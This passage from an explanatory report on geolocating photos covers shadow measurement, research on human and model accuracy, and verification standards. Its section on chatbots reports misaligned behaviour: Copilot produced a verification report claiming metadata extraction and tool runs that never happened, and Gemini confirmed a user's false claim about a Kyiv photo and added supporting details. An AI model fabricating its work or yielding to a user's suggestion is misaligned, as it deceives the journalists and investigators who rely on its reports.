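Occasionally a scene gives enough orientation for the sun to help narrow down a location. GIJN's *Using the Sun and Shadows for Geolocating Photos and Videos* describes how Youri van der Weide, a Bellingcat researcher, located an Instagram video timestamped 4:31 p.m. on 22 November 2020. The person filming spoke Portuguese and the timestamp matched the time in Portugal, so van der Weide guessed Lisbon. SunCalc put the sun in the south-west at that hour. In the video it was over the sea, to the right of the camera, so the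 camera faced south and the sea lay to the south. That excluded the areas south of the Tagus and most of the estuary north-east of the city. Van der Weide then searched the remaining coast for a wide avenue with palm trees and an elongated roundabout, and found it in Oeiras. The search took five to ten minutes. The sun ruled out most of the coastline, but he got the region from the language, the timestamp and a guess, and the street from matching landmarks.

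### What distorts the measurement

The length formula assumes level ground and an upright object, and small departures from either cause large errors. On ground that rises by 5 degrees in the direction of the shadow, an object under a 45-degree sun casts a shadow 8% too short. On ground that falls by 5 degrees, the shadow is 10% too long. Either slope moves the ring by 250 to 300 km, more than a 5% measuring error would. A post that leans 5 degrees towards its shadow causes an error of about the same size, and few people would notice the lean or the slope in a phone video.

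Perspective can cause larger errors. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* compares real measurements with lengths taken straight from the picture. The tape measurements gave a sun height of 37.4 degrees, while the picture gave 44.6, because the shadow's tip and the object were at different distances from the lens. That difference shifts the estimated location by 800 km. The sun was just past its highest point of the day when Cylab took the photo, so it never came near 44.6 degrees on 18 March, and an investigator who trusted the picture would also have rejected the true date.

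Shadows are supposed to be good for ruling out possibilities, but an error margin that covers careless pixel-counting but not slope and perspective is too narrow to support an exclusion. Investigators can reduce the error by measuring the shadow's direction on a satellite image, where perspective hardly matters, or by rebuilding the scene in 3D.

### How accurate shadows have been in tests

Sandnes (2010), in *Determining the Geographical Location of Image Scenes based on Object Shadow Lengths*, tried to locate a photographer from shadow lengths alone. One photo gives a ring of possible locations. A second photo from the same place at another hour gives another ring, and the two normally cross at two points, one in each hemisphere. A third photo usually shows which point is right, but near the equinoxes its ring also passes through both. Sandnes suggests discarding a point that falls in the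 sea.

The test used eight photos taken in Cape Town on one sunny day, chosen because each showed an upright object with a shadow running straight left or right. The best set of three gave a location 2.1 degrees of latitude and 1.2 degrees of longitude from the true one, roughly 260 km away. The worst set was off by 16.9 and 12.8 degrees, or more than 2,000 km. The best figure is generous, because Sandnes formed the sets by ranking the photos by how close their sun heights were to the correct values, which an investigator can't do without knowing the location.

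Most of the error came from perspective. In one photo, taken with the zoom, the shadow of a student walking down some steps falls on a landing. The shadow seemed to run straight across the picture but was at an angle, so its measured length was 34% too short and the calculated sun height was 11.4 degrees too high. Across all eight photos, the average error in sun height was 4.9 degrees, or 3.9 with a better model of the sun's motion. Even an error of 3.9 degrees shifts the ring of possible locations by more than 400 km.

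Better geometry makes estimates from shadows considerably more accurate. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) describes algorithms that infer the sun's position from shadows and compare it with the position implied by the claimed time and place. In a test on 84 photos, the errors reached 1.91 degrees in sun height and 2.44 degrees in direction. Errors of that size would still allow a photo to be timed to within about ten minutes in favourable conditions, but would put the ring of possible locations about 200 km off.

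Fixed cameras do better because they record the sun's movement. Lalonde, Narasimhan and Efros (2010), in *What do the Sun and the Sky tell us about the Camera?*, combined the sun's position with the appearance of the sky in webcam sequences and located the cameras with a mean error of 110 km. *Geo-Location Estimation from Two Shadow Trajectories* shows that the paths of two shadows across the ground can also give latitude and longitude, even if the objects casting them are out of frame. Investigators rarely have such footage. A clip of an attack may last thirty seconds, during which the sun's direction changes by about an eighth of a degree.

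*SUNDIAL* (2023), a system that reconstructs 3D scenes from satellite images, is an exception to these large errors. It estimated the time of capture to within 5 minutes when given the place, and the place to within 4 miles when given the time. Satellite images come with a known orientation, and the system works out the heights of buildings as it goes. It also seems to have started from sun directions supplied with the images. The sun's position is evidently informative enough to locate a picture within a few kilometres, but a street photo usually lacks the compass direction and 3D layout needed to measure it.

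### How well people judge shadows by eye

In 2016 an Indian couple offered photos stamped 6:25 a.m. on 23 May as proof that they had climbed Everest. The shadows suggested a time closer to noon, and after an investigation Nepal concluded that the photos were faked and banned the couple from its mountains for ten years. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) opens with this case. On level ground, a climber's shadow would have been about three and a half times the climber's height at 6:25 and about an eighth of it at noon. A steep slope or a bad camera angle is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

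Smaller discrepancies are much harder to see. In one experiment, 102 online volunteers looked at computer-generated city scenes and judged whether one lamp post's shadow was consistent with the others. They had unlimited time and had been told that each scene had a single light source. They were right 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones. Their confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

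In other experiments the volunteers placed the shadow themselves, and about half put it within 10 degrees of the correct angle. If an investigator estimates a photo's time from shadow direction, a 10-degree error would shift the result by about 40 minutes on average. When 114 people tried to pick the consistent version of a scene from eleven, 25% chose correctly, compared with 9% for guessing.

The scenes contained enough information to answer with certainty. A straight line drawn from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source, so in a genuine scene lit by one source all such lines meet at one point. Nightingale and colleagues conclude that the volunteers mostly did not use this method, or used it badly. Investigators draw the lines and use SunCalc because their eyes are unreliable too. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what trained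 people achieve with tools, but a good reason to distrust anyone, expert or not, who says that the shadows in a photo "look wrong". No published experiment appears to measure how accurately working investigators time photos from shadows; Bellingcat's six-minute error comes from a single worked example.

### How models do with shadows and time

Large vision-language models can roughly identify which way a shadow falls. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada et al., 2026) tested 19 open models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 458 real scenes. Gemini did best, identifying whether a shadow fell to the left or the right 92% of the time, compared with 98% for people. With five directions to choose from, Gemini scored 75% and people 85%.

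Finer readings were poor. When asked for the direction as an hour on a clock face, the best of several models was exactly right 31% of the time and within one hour-mark, or 30 degrees, 44% of the time. The sun's direction changes by 30 degrees in about two hours. The models also gave only the direction on the screen, which still has to be converted to a compass direction before it can be used to estimate the time.

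The models did much worse when they had to relate a shadow to the rest of the scene. The researchers made false versions of the photos by mirroring an object and its shadow but leaving the background unchanged, then asked which of two pictures was physically correct. Gemini chose correctly 63% of the time and GPT-5 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The human baseline, three master's students, scored 91%. Asking the open models to reason step by step made no useful difference.

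| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visible shadow to the left or right? | 50% | 88% | 92% | 98% |
| Where would a removed shadow fall (three choices)? | 33% | 46% | 51% | 86% |
| Which of two pictures has the correct shadow? | 50% | 54% | 63% | 91% |

The students scored 91%, compared with the 61% that Nightingale and colleagues measured, and much of the difference probably comes from the size of the errors. Mirroring typically turned the shadow by about 150 degrees, and the students could also compare the two versions side by side. This makes the models' failure more surprising, because they mostly missed errors that people find obvious.

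This weakness may also be fairly easy to repair. Morita and colleagues let each open model prompt an image editor to draw the shadow expected in the scene, then compare the two pictures with the drawing. The average score on the two-picture task rose from 51% to 74%, and the best model reached 90%. An image generator trained to produce realistic pictures had evidently learned where shadows go, but a plausible drawing is still far from a measurement an investigator could defend.

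*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could identify the local time, season, country and coordinates of 1,455 photos from 80 countries. The photos had few landmarks and little text. The best model was within an hour of the true time for 34% of photos, compared with 58% for experts (geology and geography graduates) and 42% for undergraduates. The lowest average error for any model was 3 hours 36 minutes, while the experts' was 1 hour 36 minutes.

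Models were better than the experts at working out where the same photos were taken, despite being much worse at working out when. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right country for 78% of the photos, compared with 68% for the experts, and its coordinates were slightly closer on average (893 km off, compared with 1,040 km). Calling a model "superhuman" at geolocation as a whole can therefore mislead, because a model can recognise a country from its architecture and vegetation without being able to interpret the light.

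The errors support that reading. Models tended to answer with popular round hours. They also confused sunrise with sunset, which can produce errors of around 11 hours. Sun and shadow cues helped GPT-5 mini identify the season, but its accuracy on clock time stayed below 25% whatever cues the photo contained. In 16% of its answers, the clock time was more than an hour outside the phase of day it named for the same photo.

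Still, *TimeSpot* doesn't test what investigators do, because neither the people nor the models in it knew the place or the date. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a correct sun position does not give the hour without the date, the location and the compass orientation. Without these, people and models have to go by the general look of the light. Specialised models do this by design. *GT-Loc* learns to place images, locations and times in one shared mathematical space, then picks the month and hour closest to a new photo. A successor, *TIGeR* (Shatwell, Swetha and Shah, 2026), was trained on 4.5 million images with known times and places and improved time-of-day prediction by up to 8% over earlier methods. Such a model might give investigators a reason to look more closely at a photo claimed to be from dawn, but it doesn't produce a line on a satellite image that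 somebody else can check.

No published test appears to have asked LVLMs to measure the sun's height or compass direction from a photo, or to work out what time a photo was taken when given the place and date. Results from such a test could differ a lot from the ones above. A model that can run code can calculate the sun's position exactly for any place and minute. It would still have to find the tip of the right shadow, match it to a satellite image and allow for the slope of the ground, and the clock-face scores suggest that it would be worse at this measuring than at the calculation. The newest models in the tests above also date from June 2026 or earlier.

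Better shadow reading would do little to improve location accuracy. Someone who measures a shadow to within 5% and knows the exact minute is still left with up to 9 million square kilometres, so neither a person nor a model could meet a 50-metre threshold from shadow length alone. A shadow task for models should supply a place and a claimed time, which is sometimes false, and count how often the model rejects false claims and how often it wrongly rejects true ones. The task should include photos on slopes and at awkward angles, where a careful investigator would widen the margin or decline to rule anything out.

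## How a location is accepted as proven

An investigator who has matched the landmarks and checked the shadows has good reasons to believe a photo comes from one place, but nobody else has tested those reasons. Several organisations have written down the steps they require before publishing a location as a finding.

### From a match to a finding

The match must rely on several independent features, because in the invented city of 10,000 junctions, about ten wrong junctions still matched on three features. The investigator then tries to disprove the match by looking for details that differ and working out why the next-best candidate doesn't fit.

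Possible court cases are another reason to look for contrary evidence. *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (2022), by Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), sets out procedures for a unit the two organisations ran together. (The unit closed in July 2025, according to GLAN's *The Justice & Accountability Unit*.) Its investigators had to look for information pointing away from a violation of the laws of war, which a future defendant might need, as well as information pointing towards one. They also recorded their search terms, and a browser plug-in saved every page they visited.

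Such a log is also useful outside court, because it shows readers whether other evidence had already pointed to the town or the investigator found the match by searching ten towns. But the procedure is slow, and Bellingcat and GLAN warn that it may not suit organisations that need to process a lot of material quickly.

A second person then reviews the work. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees first. If an analyst gets 5% of locations wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, about 2.6% of the locations that pass are still wrong. A reviewer who starts from the analyst's annotated match will probably catch fewer, because the lines and boxes draw attention to the features that agree. Having the reviewer locate the photo from scratch is a much stronger check, but it roughly doubles the work. At Mahibere Dego, the 250-metre disagreement was found only because two teams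 had worked on the footage separately.

The investigator also publishes the evidence in a form others can check. Geoconfirmed's volunteers publish each location with a breakdown of the landmarks, lines of sight and other visual cues, according to the project's self-description in beSpacific's *GeoConfirmed*. The breakdown is usually a frame from the video beside a satellite image, with matching features marked in matching colours. A reader can check such a pair in minutes, even if the search took days. EBU Spotlight's *Investigative geolocation*, a guide for newsrooms, also recommends comparing the coordinates in at least two mapping sources and using old photos to make sure that the building was there at the time.

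### Leaving a photo unverified

Sometimes there is too little evidence to prove a location. Amnesty International's *Not Everything is Verifiable, But That's OK* describes an attempt to locate a photo of a freight container at a port in Viet Nam. Amnesty suspected that the timber inside came from protected forests in Cambodia. The exporter shipped to only two Vietnamese cities, Hai Phong and Ho Chi Minh City, so the investigator expected to find the place.

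The container had a tracking number, but the shipping company's tracking site required a login. Containers from five companies were visible, but an hour of searching showed that all five served both cities. The investigator couldn't match the coloured stacks of containers to a satellite image because ports move them daily, the exact date was uncertain, and clouds had covered both cities all week. The only remaining clue was the dusty, unpaved ground, and after a few more hours the investigator had a dozen possible spots across the two cities. A colleague gave a second opinion, and they left the photo unverified.

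If the twelve spots were equally likely, a guess at one of them would have had about an 8% chance of being right. Amnesty considered the location unfit to publish, but choosing between the two cities at random would still average nearly 3,700 of GeoGuessr's 5,000 points. The cities are about 1,100 km apart, so a guess at the wrong one earns about 2,400 points and a guess at the right one earns nearly 5,000.

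The decision was partly about time. The photo was not essential to Amnesty's case, and the investigator would probably have kept searching if it had been. An investigator's coverage therefore depends on how much each photo matters as well as how hard it is to locate, which makes it awkward to compare with the coverage of a model that spends a few minutes on every photo.

### What the written standards require

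The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) first released in 2020, is the most general of the standards. It divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content, with geolocation as one of several checks on the content. Under the protocol, reports should describe the methods well enough for others to repeat them, include evidence that favours the accused, and identify gaps or uncertainties that could affect the findings. OHCHR also recommends peer review where circumstances and confidentiality allow, but only in a footnote. Two investigators could follow all of this and still disagree about whether a particular match is good enough.

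CIR comes closer to setting a threshold by requiring "a high degree of confidence" in the place and date, but it doesn't give a number. Accuracy rates of 99% and 95% could both fit that definition, but in the database described earlier, which holds more than 10,000 verified items, the first would mean about 100 wrong locations and the second about 500. CIR is more specific about what "verified" doesn't cover. Its analysts may verify that a video shows an explosion in Kabul without being able to confirm how many people died or how the incident unfolded.

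Airwars, which records civilian casualties of air and artillery strikes, has the clearest rules on spatial precision. Under Airwars's *Methodology*, a location counts as "exact" only if images of the incident prove it, and the researchers publish those images with an annotated satellite view. If witnesses say that a strike hit a named school but no image shows the damage there, the location is classed as "nearby landmark", because the strike might have landed next door. When the evidence is weaker, the researchers give only a street, neighbourhood, village, town or larger area, up to a province. Readers can see from the label how precise a location the evidence supports, which avoids the false precision of Amnesty's six decimal places at Mahibere Dego.

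*Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a guide for judges and fact-finding bodies, explains the common techniques and treats location as one issue alongside the image's authenticity, metadata, source and time. Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott (2024), who worked on the guide, argue that such images can help courts only if courts can reliably assess their authenticity. According to *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, which draws on interviews with international judges and a fictional jury trial, judges and jurors want corroboration and consider expert testimony crucial. Who qualifies as an expert is still unsettled. Some international judges have been openly sceptical of open-source material, but Murray and colleagues found that these judges objected mostly to reports by non-governmental organisations that relied on unidentified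 sources, rather than to eyewitness footage.

None of the Protocol's chapters on verification and reporting, the methodologies of CIR and Airwars, or Geoconfirmed's description of its work gives an error rate, or a distance in metres within which a location counts as right. Providers of satellite imagery do publish figures for positional accuracy, as Bellingcat's *About Maps and Satellites* explains. One is CE90, the distance from their true positions within which 90% of the points in an image fall. An investigator can therefore know how far off the reference image is likely to be without knowing how often investigators choose the wrong street.

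The lack of accuracy figures for investigators is tolerable in a single case, because a reader who can see six matching features can judge the evidence without knowing the investigator's track record. If a model returns only coordinates, the reader has nothing to inspect and must rely on the model's error rate on similar photos. The missing figures become a problem when someone claims that a model is better or worse than investigators, because there is no agreed figure for investigators' accuracy.

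### A real place in a false picture

Landmark matching tests the background of a picture, but the allegation usually concerns something in the foreground, such as an explosion, a body or a group of soldiers. If someone adds an explosion to a real video of a street, the buildings stay the same, so an investigator will still find the right street and every feature will match.

This used to matter less because a convincing edit took skill and a fabricated scene rarely looked much like any real place. Suppose, for illustration, that half the images in a collection are genuine, and investigators can match 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the fakes to the place claimed. A match then raises the chance that an image is genuine from 50% to 90%. If most fakes are edits of real photos, so that 60% of them match, a match raises it only to 60%. The geolocation is just as accurate as before, but it is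 much weaker evidence that the event happened.

Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* describes an unresolved case. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is another name for this kind of research.) In June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video, apparently filmed from a CCTV screen, of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajirish, in northern Tehran. Fact-checkers declared it genuine. Some of them had matched the buildings and compared the video with other verified footage, and one gave precise coordinates for two strikes. Specialists in detecting AI-generated images then pointed to local blurring and the odd way the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians as possible signs that someone had altered the video with AI. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened or where, only whether this video is a record of them.

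According to the Reuters Institute article, video generators still get the details of real places wrong, so fakes that are both physically coherent and reliably locatable are not yet a widespread threat. Altered authentic footage is the more immediate problem. The article's example comes from staff at the human rights video organisation WITNESS, who wrote it. They started with a photo of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, and used an AI image editor to restore the building and add a CCTV timestamp of 15 October 2025. When they asked Gemini when the picture was taken, its answer cited the shadows and street activity as support for the false timestamp. The fire came up only when they asked whether the photo showed the building as it looked now.

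News reports of the fire or a recent satellite image could have exposed this fake, but a shadow check alone could not if the shadows matched the timestamp. More generally, protection against fakes comes from checks that don't involve landmarks: tracing the earliest copy, examining the account that posted it, and comparing the footage with video of the same event from other cameras. This comparison helps because several independent recordings are much harder to fake consistently than one.

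### Models under the same rule

In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots on basic fact-checking, using ten news photos by professional photojournalists. It asked whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 queries, or 5%, produced the right place, date and photographer.

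The 5% measures more than geolocation, because an answer with the right street but the wrong photographer counted as a failure. The chatbots were best at identifying places, then dates, then photographers. The photos had appeared widely in the news, so a fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words, which is how one of them mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine.

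GPT-5, the newest model in the test, was right just over a quarter of the time, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. If each chatbot received 40 queries, GPT-5 produced at least 11 of the seven chatbots' 14 successes. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and because accuracy rose so much from one release to the next, the overall success rate is a poor guide to current models.

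In one chatbot failure, Microsoft's Copilot produced a complete but false verification report on a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have extracted the camera's metadata, run the image through three reverse image search engines, used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder and consulted US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. But the uploaded file was a screenshot with no camera metadata. Shadow Finder couldn't have confirmed the cathedral either, because it draws only a ring of possible locations.

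This report had nearly everything the written standards require, including named tools, several methods and a stated conclusion. Someone had to repeat the steps to discover that they had never been carried out. If a standard only requires a model to list its methods, the model could easily make them up. Requiring the outputs, such as the search result, the satellite image and the marked features, makes invented steps much easier to catch.

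The chatbots also made mistakes in weighing evidence that investigators' habits are meant to prevent. Grok noticed a Spanish-looking number plate and southern European buildings in a photo of the Valencia floods, but gave more weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the scene in Venice, Italy. An investigator looking for contrary evidence would have started with the number plate. Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photos AI-generated. GPT-5 treated its failure to find a copy of a Reuters photo of Gaza in the news as evidence that the photo was AI-generated. With slower research modes turned on, the chatbots were less likely to decline to answer or express doubt, but they did not necessarily give more correct answers.

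AI models also make replication difficult, because another investigator who follows the same steps on the same material should reach the same location. The WITNESS researchers asked Gemini about a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, and it identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photo was from the Los Angeles fires and asked it to confirm this, it agreed and added supporting details. ChatGPT offered two possible Gaza border crossings as the location of an AI-generated video that showed no real place. A model that tends to accept the location a user suggests is least reliable for testing a claimed location, which is the main thing investigators would want it to do.

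### Scoring the clues

A benchmark can give credit for evidence as well as for the answer. EarthWhere, the test presented in *Where on Earth?*, has 810 images. For 500 of them, all panoramas, the model chooses between four countries, and the wrong options are usually neighbouring countries. The other 310 need a more precise answer, usually a town, a street or coordinates. They come from videos on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in which people explain step by step how they located a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed the videos and extracted possible clues. Seven PhD students then checked them, which left 861 clues, or just under three per image. Each clue describes something visible, such as a road marking or a type of pole, but not the conclusion drawn from it.

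The simplest "thinking score" is the share of these clues that a model uses in its written reasoning. Since some clues narrow the search far more than others, the researchers also weighted them by Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The weight of clue *i* is

$$w_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

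*C* is the full set of clues for the image, and *v(S)* is the quality, from 0 to 1, of the answer someone could give from the clues in *S* alone. The formula measures how much the clue improves the answer when it turns up, averaged over every order in which the clues could turn up.

Suppose an invented photo has two clues, a Spanish number plate and a legible street name. The plate alone supports an answer worth 0.2, the street name alone 0.8, and the two together still 0.8, because the street name already implies the country. The plate adds 0.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.1. The street name adds 0.8 or 0.6, so its weight is 0.7. A model that mentions only the plate scores 0.5 on the simple measure but 0.1 on the weighted one. The weighted score is closer to how an investigator thinks about evidence, because it gives more credit for the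 clue that rules out other places.

The researchers tested 13 models. The YouTube pictures come mostly from Europe and America. Of the YouTube pictures that required coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search placed 66% within 1 km of the true location, with a thinking score of 0.80. GPT-5 with web search placed 64% within 1 km, but its thinking score was only 0.35. Without web search, GPT-5 placed 51% within 1 km, and its thinking score rose to 0.52. On the Bilibili pictures, which come mostly from China, no model placed more than about 6% within 1 km.

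Across models and settings, the correlation between the weighted thinking score and answer quality ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 and averaged about 0.25, which means that differences in the clues used account for only about 6% of the variation in answer quality. Models often identified several clues correctly but missed the decisive one. The researchers attribute GPT-5's especially weak correlation to users seeing only a summary of its reasoning.

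*Where on Earth?* treats a higher correlation as a sign that a model's reasoning is more faithful, meaning that its stated reasons produced the answer. This seems too generous, because a model can mention a road marking but base its answer on something else, or find the right place from a detail that no annotator listed. The score also does not penalize invented clues, so a model that cites three real features and five imaginary ones gets full marks if the real ones are on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best overall accuracy, also extracted the candidate clues, estimated their value and graded the written answers. The students' checks and good agreement with human graders reduce the risk of favouritism, but an independent grader would be better.

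A more direct way to test faithfulness is to change the evidence and check whether the answer changes. If a model's stated reason for naming a town is a shop sign, the tester can blur the sign and ask again. An unchanged answer suggests that the sign was not needed, although several clues might each have been sufficient. The WITNESS researchers did something similar when they added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a photo of the Spanish floods. Gemini then wrongly identified the scene as an earthquake rescue in Morocco, so the added details evidently affected its answer.

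The map-tool claims in The Paper's test and the false match in *What Words Keep of a Place*, both from 2026 and described earlier, also give reason for caution, but these examples don't show how often such problems occur. *GeoRC* compares models' explanations with those of expert game players. This tests whether a model's reasons resemble an expert's, but not whether the model used those reasons to reach its answer.

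A model's location can be verified even if the reasons it gives aren't the ones that led it there. Investigators also have hunches they can't explain, and Geoconfirmed's readers judge the marked-up images without knowing how a volunteer first thought of the street. A model could meet the same standard by returning the photo and a satellite image with the matching features marked, a list of mismatches, the other candidates it rejected, and the precision of the location. A person could then check the match directly.

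## What is known about investigators' accuracy and failures

The written standards give no error rate, and published research provides little evidence of investigators' accuracy. Only one experiment, from 2019, seems to have asked professional investigators to find places that the testers already knew. Ten people were scored on one photo each, and six found the right spot. Three older experiments, from 2013, 2016 and 2017, tested paid online workers, game players and novices instead. No organisation appears to have published an error rate for the locations that passed its own review and were released under its name.

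### One photo each

The 2019 experiment tested GroundTruth, a system Venkatagiri and colleagues built to let an investigator search satellite imagery together with a crowd of paid online workers. The participants were 567 workers and 11 experts from journalism, law enforcement, war-zone investigation, financial intelligence and similar fields. All the experts had verified or geolocated images at least weekly for a year or more.

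Each expert chose a photo from 24 Google Street View scenes. The researchers had picked the places at random within a mix of climates, population densities and languages, leaving out famous sights. To keep the task manageable, they also told each expert that the location was inside a given rectangle on the map, which was 240 to 300 times the size of the area in the photo.

The expert then spent up to ten minutes drawing the scene as it would look from above. The system divided the search area into square cells 100 to 500 metres wide, and three workers compared each cell with the drawing. Meanwhile, the expert searched the same imagery on a map that coloured each cell according to the workers' votes. The expert had to name one cell within 30 minutes.

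| Where the photo was taken | Search area (km²) | Expert's answer | Minutes taken | Did the crowd keep the right cell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, Sweden | 11.5 | Right cell | 2 | Yes |
| Cape Town, South Africa | 1.9 | Right cell | 3 | No |
| Fort McPherson, Canada | 7.7 | Right cell | 6 | Yes |
| Southampton, UK | 2.4 | Right cell | 6 | Yes |
| Honolulu, US | 1.4 | Right cell | 10 | No |
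| Dubai, UAE | 36 | Right cell | 27 | Yes |
| Albuquerque, US | 1.9 | 100 m off | 23 | Yes |
| Simav, Turkey | 1.4 | 200 m off | 14 | Yes |
| Majorca, Spain | 7.7 | 400 m off | 25 | No |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1.4 | 700 m off | 29 | Yes |
| Jambi, Indonesia | 1.4 | Accepted a wrong place | 6 | Right cell not in the area |

A blind guess among the 144 to 288 cells would be right less than 1% of the time, so six hits out of ten show real skill. But with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on such photos runs from 26% to 88%. A hit is also less precise than investigators usually need, since the right cell in Dubai was 500 metres wide.

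The Bangkok expert looked at the right cell, which the crowd had marked as a strong match, and thought it was possible. He then excluded it because some features in the satellite image didn't match the photo, which he attributed to the angle of the image. Near the end of his time, he chose a cell 700 metres away. He made the opposite error to investigators who accept wrong places because they excuse mismatches too easily.

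The experts on the Simav and Majorca tasks both chose places that looked like the photo, and both had doubts. One found the imagery too coarse to be certain. The other had changed her mind after first disagreeing with the crowd about the cell, and wanted another hour to check it and keep searching. In ordinary work they would probably have kept looking or published nothing. If both had abstained, coverage would have fallen from 100% to 80% and reliability would have risen from 60% to 75%. The test measured how well experts search under a time limit, not how often their published locations are wrong.

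Drawing skill may have affected accuracy. The three experts who were least confident about drawing from above also had the three largest errors, although with so few people this could easily be chance. The experts predicted difficulty poorly. Before starting, they rated three of the ten photos as extremely difficult, but they located two of those, one in three minutes.

The Jambi session is the most worrying. The researchers gave this expert an area that did not contain the location, and after six minutes he thought he had found it, although he said it would be hard to confirm without recent, high-quality imagery. In the other ten sessions, speed was a fairly good sign of accuracy, because five of the six right answers took ten minutes or less and every wrong one took at least 14. The expert's mistake is partly excusable because the researchers had told participants that the location was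 in the area. But investigators often start from a claimed location that is false, and accepting a lookalike there is the error that does the most harm. GroundTruth tested for this error once, and one false acceptance in one trial is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

All the experts also had help from a crowd, which ruled out 43% of the search area on average. In three of the ten scored sessions, the crowd wrongly ruled out the cell containing the correct location, though two of those experts still found it. Venkatagiri and colleagues had no comparison group of experts working alone, because it would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the study can't show whether the crowd raised or lowered the score.

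### What crowds got wrong

The GroundTruth paper also mentions false-positive rates "as high as 64.1%" for crowds. This figure comes from a study of novices screening map cells, *Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017), and is not the share of locations people get wrong. The researchers gave 540 online workers an overhead drawing of a street scene and satellite imagery divided into 16 cells, one of which was right. Workers marked each cell "Yes / Maybe" or "No". The researchers then grouped the workers in threes and kept a cell if any of the three had accepted it, because losing the right cell is worse than keeping a wrong one.

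With the sparse drawings, which showed only roads and paths, the average trio kept 64.1% of the wrong cells. With the medium drawings, which added building outlines and road markings, it kept 42.3%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the high figure comes from the rule that a trio keeps a cell if any one worker accepts it. If three workers judge independently and each accepts only 29% of the wrong cells, the trio will keep 64% of them. The trios also kept the right cell 92% of the time with the sparse drawings and 98% with the medium ones. Screening is useful even if it passes half the map to an expert, and the 64.1% does not measure how often the expert then picks the wrong place.

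In a second experiment with another 540 workers, trios that saw only the street photo kept the right cell 78% of the time, compared with 98% for trios that saw only the overhead drawing. Most of the novices' misses apparently came from failing to imagine the scene from above. However, a researcher had made those drawings while looking at the satellite imagery. In the GroundTruth sessions, where experts drew from the photo alone, the crowd kept the right cell only seven times in ten.

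The largest and oldest human baseline is a 2013 experiment, reprinted in *Multimodal Location Estimation of Videos and Images* (Choi and Friedland, 2015), in which online workers placed 1,000 Flickr videos on a map. To qualify, a worker had to place at least eight of ten practice videos within 5 km of the true location, and only 84 of 290 did. The researchers' own volunteers passed at a similar rate, 34%. Three qualified workers then located each video, first from the sound alone, then with the picture, then with the uploader's text as well. They could use any website, including Street View.

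With all of that information, people came closer than the best algorithm of the time on 59% of the videos. But this figure uses the best of three human answers for each video, which can't be identified without knowing the true location. The result reversed when the researchers used the second-best answer, which is nearer to what a typical worker would give, and the algorithm was closer on 60% of the videos.

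The algorithm is long obsolete and relied heavily on text that uploaders had attached, and the human participants were not investigators. Anyone comparing current models with investigators can reuse this experiment's screening procedure and its lesson about best-of-three scoring, but not its numbers.

### Mistakes that left a record

Outside experiments, the causes of geolocation errors are rarely documented. Even in experiments, researchers usually record the size of an error but not the reasoning behind it. As an exception, Mehta, North and Luther (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Human Performance in Image Geolocation Tasks*, asked 15 people to think aloud while playing GeoGuessr. Nine were regular players, whose average error was a tenth of the novices'. One novice became convinced that a road in Nevada was in Colorado. He later misread a sign for Route 401 as Route 40, which passes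 through Colorado, and took it as confirmation. His final guess was far from the true location.

Professionals make the same mistake and usually spend longer on it. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* describes a 19-month search for a base shown on Ukrainian military television. The country's defence ministry told a Dutch reporter that the footage came from near an airfield in Kramatorsk, but Bellingcat and others found no match within 10 km. They then concentrated on a barely visible tower in the background, which they thought was a television tower and hoped to find on a list of such towers. The investigators later warned that fixing on details like this can cause tunnel vision and lead to dead ends. The ministry's answer delayed them, but they did not accept it without a match, and that requirement is the procedure's main protection against a confident source.

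Benjamin Den Braber, a CIR investigator who works on Afghanistan, says in CIR's *The challenges of open source research in conflict zones* that mistakes are common among the growing number of social media accounts that publish geolocation and satellite analysis. One account posted satellite images of a facility in Iran and mistook cloud shadows for craters from Israeli strikes. The account may well have identified the right facility, in which case checking only the location would have missed the error.

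None of these accounts includes an error count. Bellingcat's *OSHIT* (2024) is a guide to seven common failings in open-source research, such as not giving the original source of a video. In the guide, which GIJN reprinted, Bellingcat writes that everybody makes mistakes and that good researchers correct theirs quickly. But neither Bellingcat nor any newsroom or rights group appears to have published a count of the locations it got wrong.

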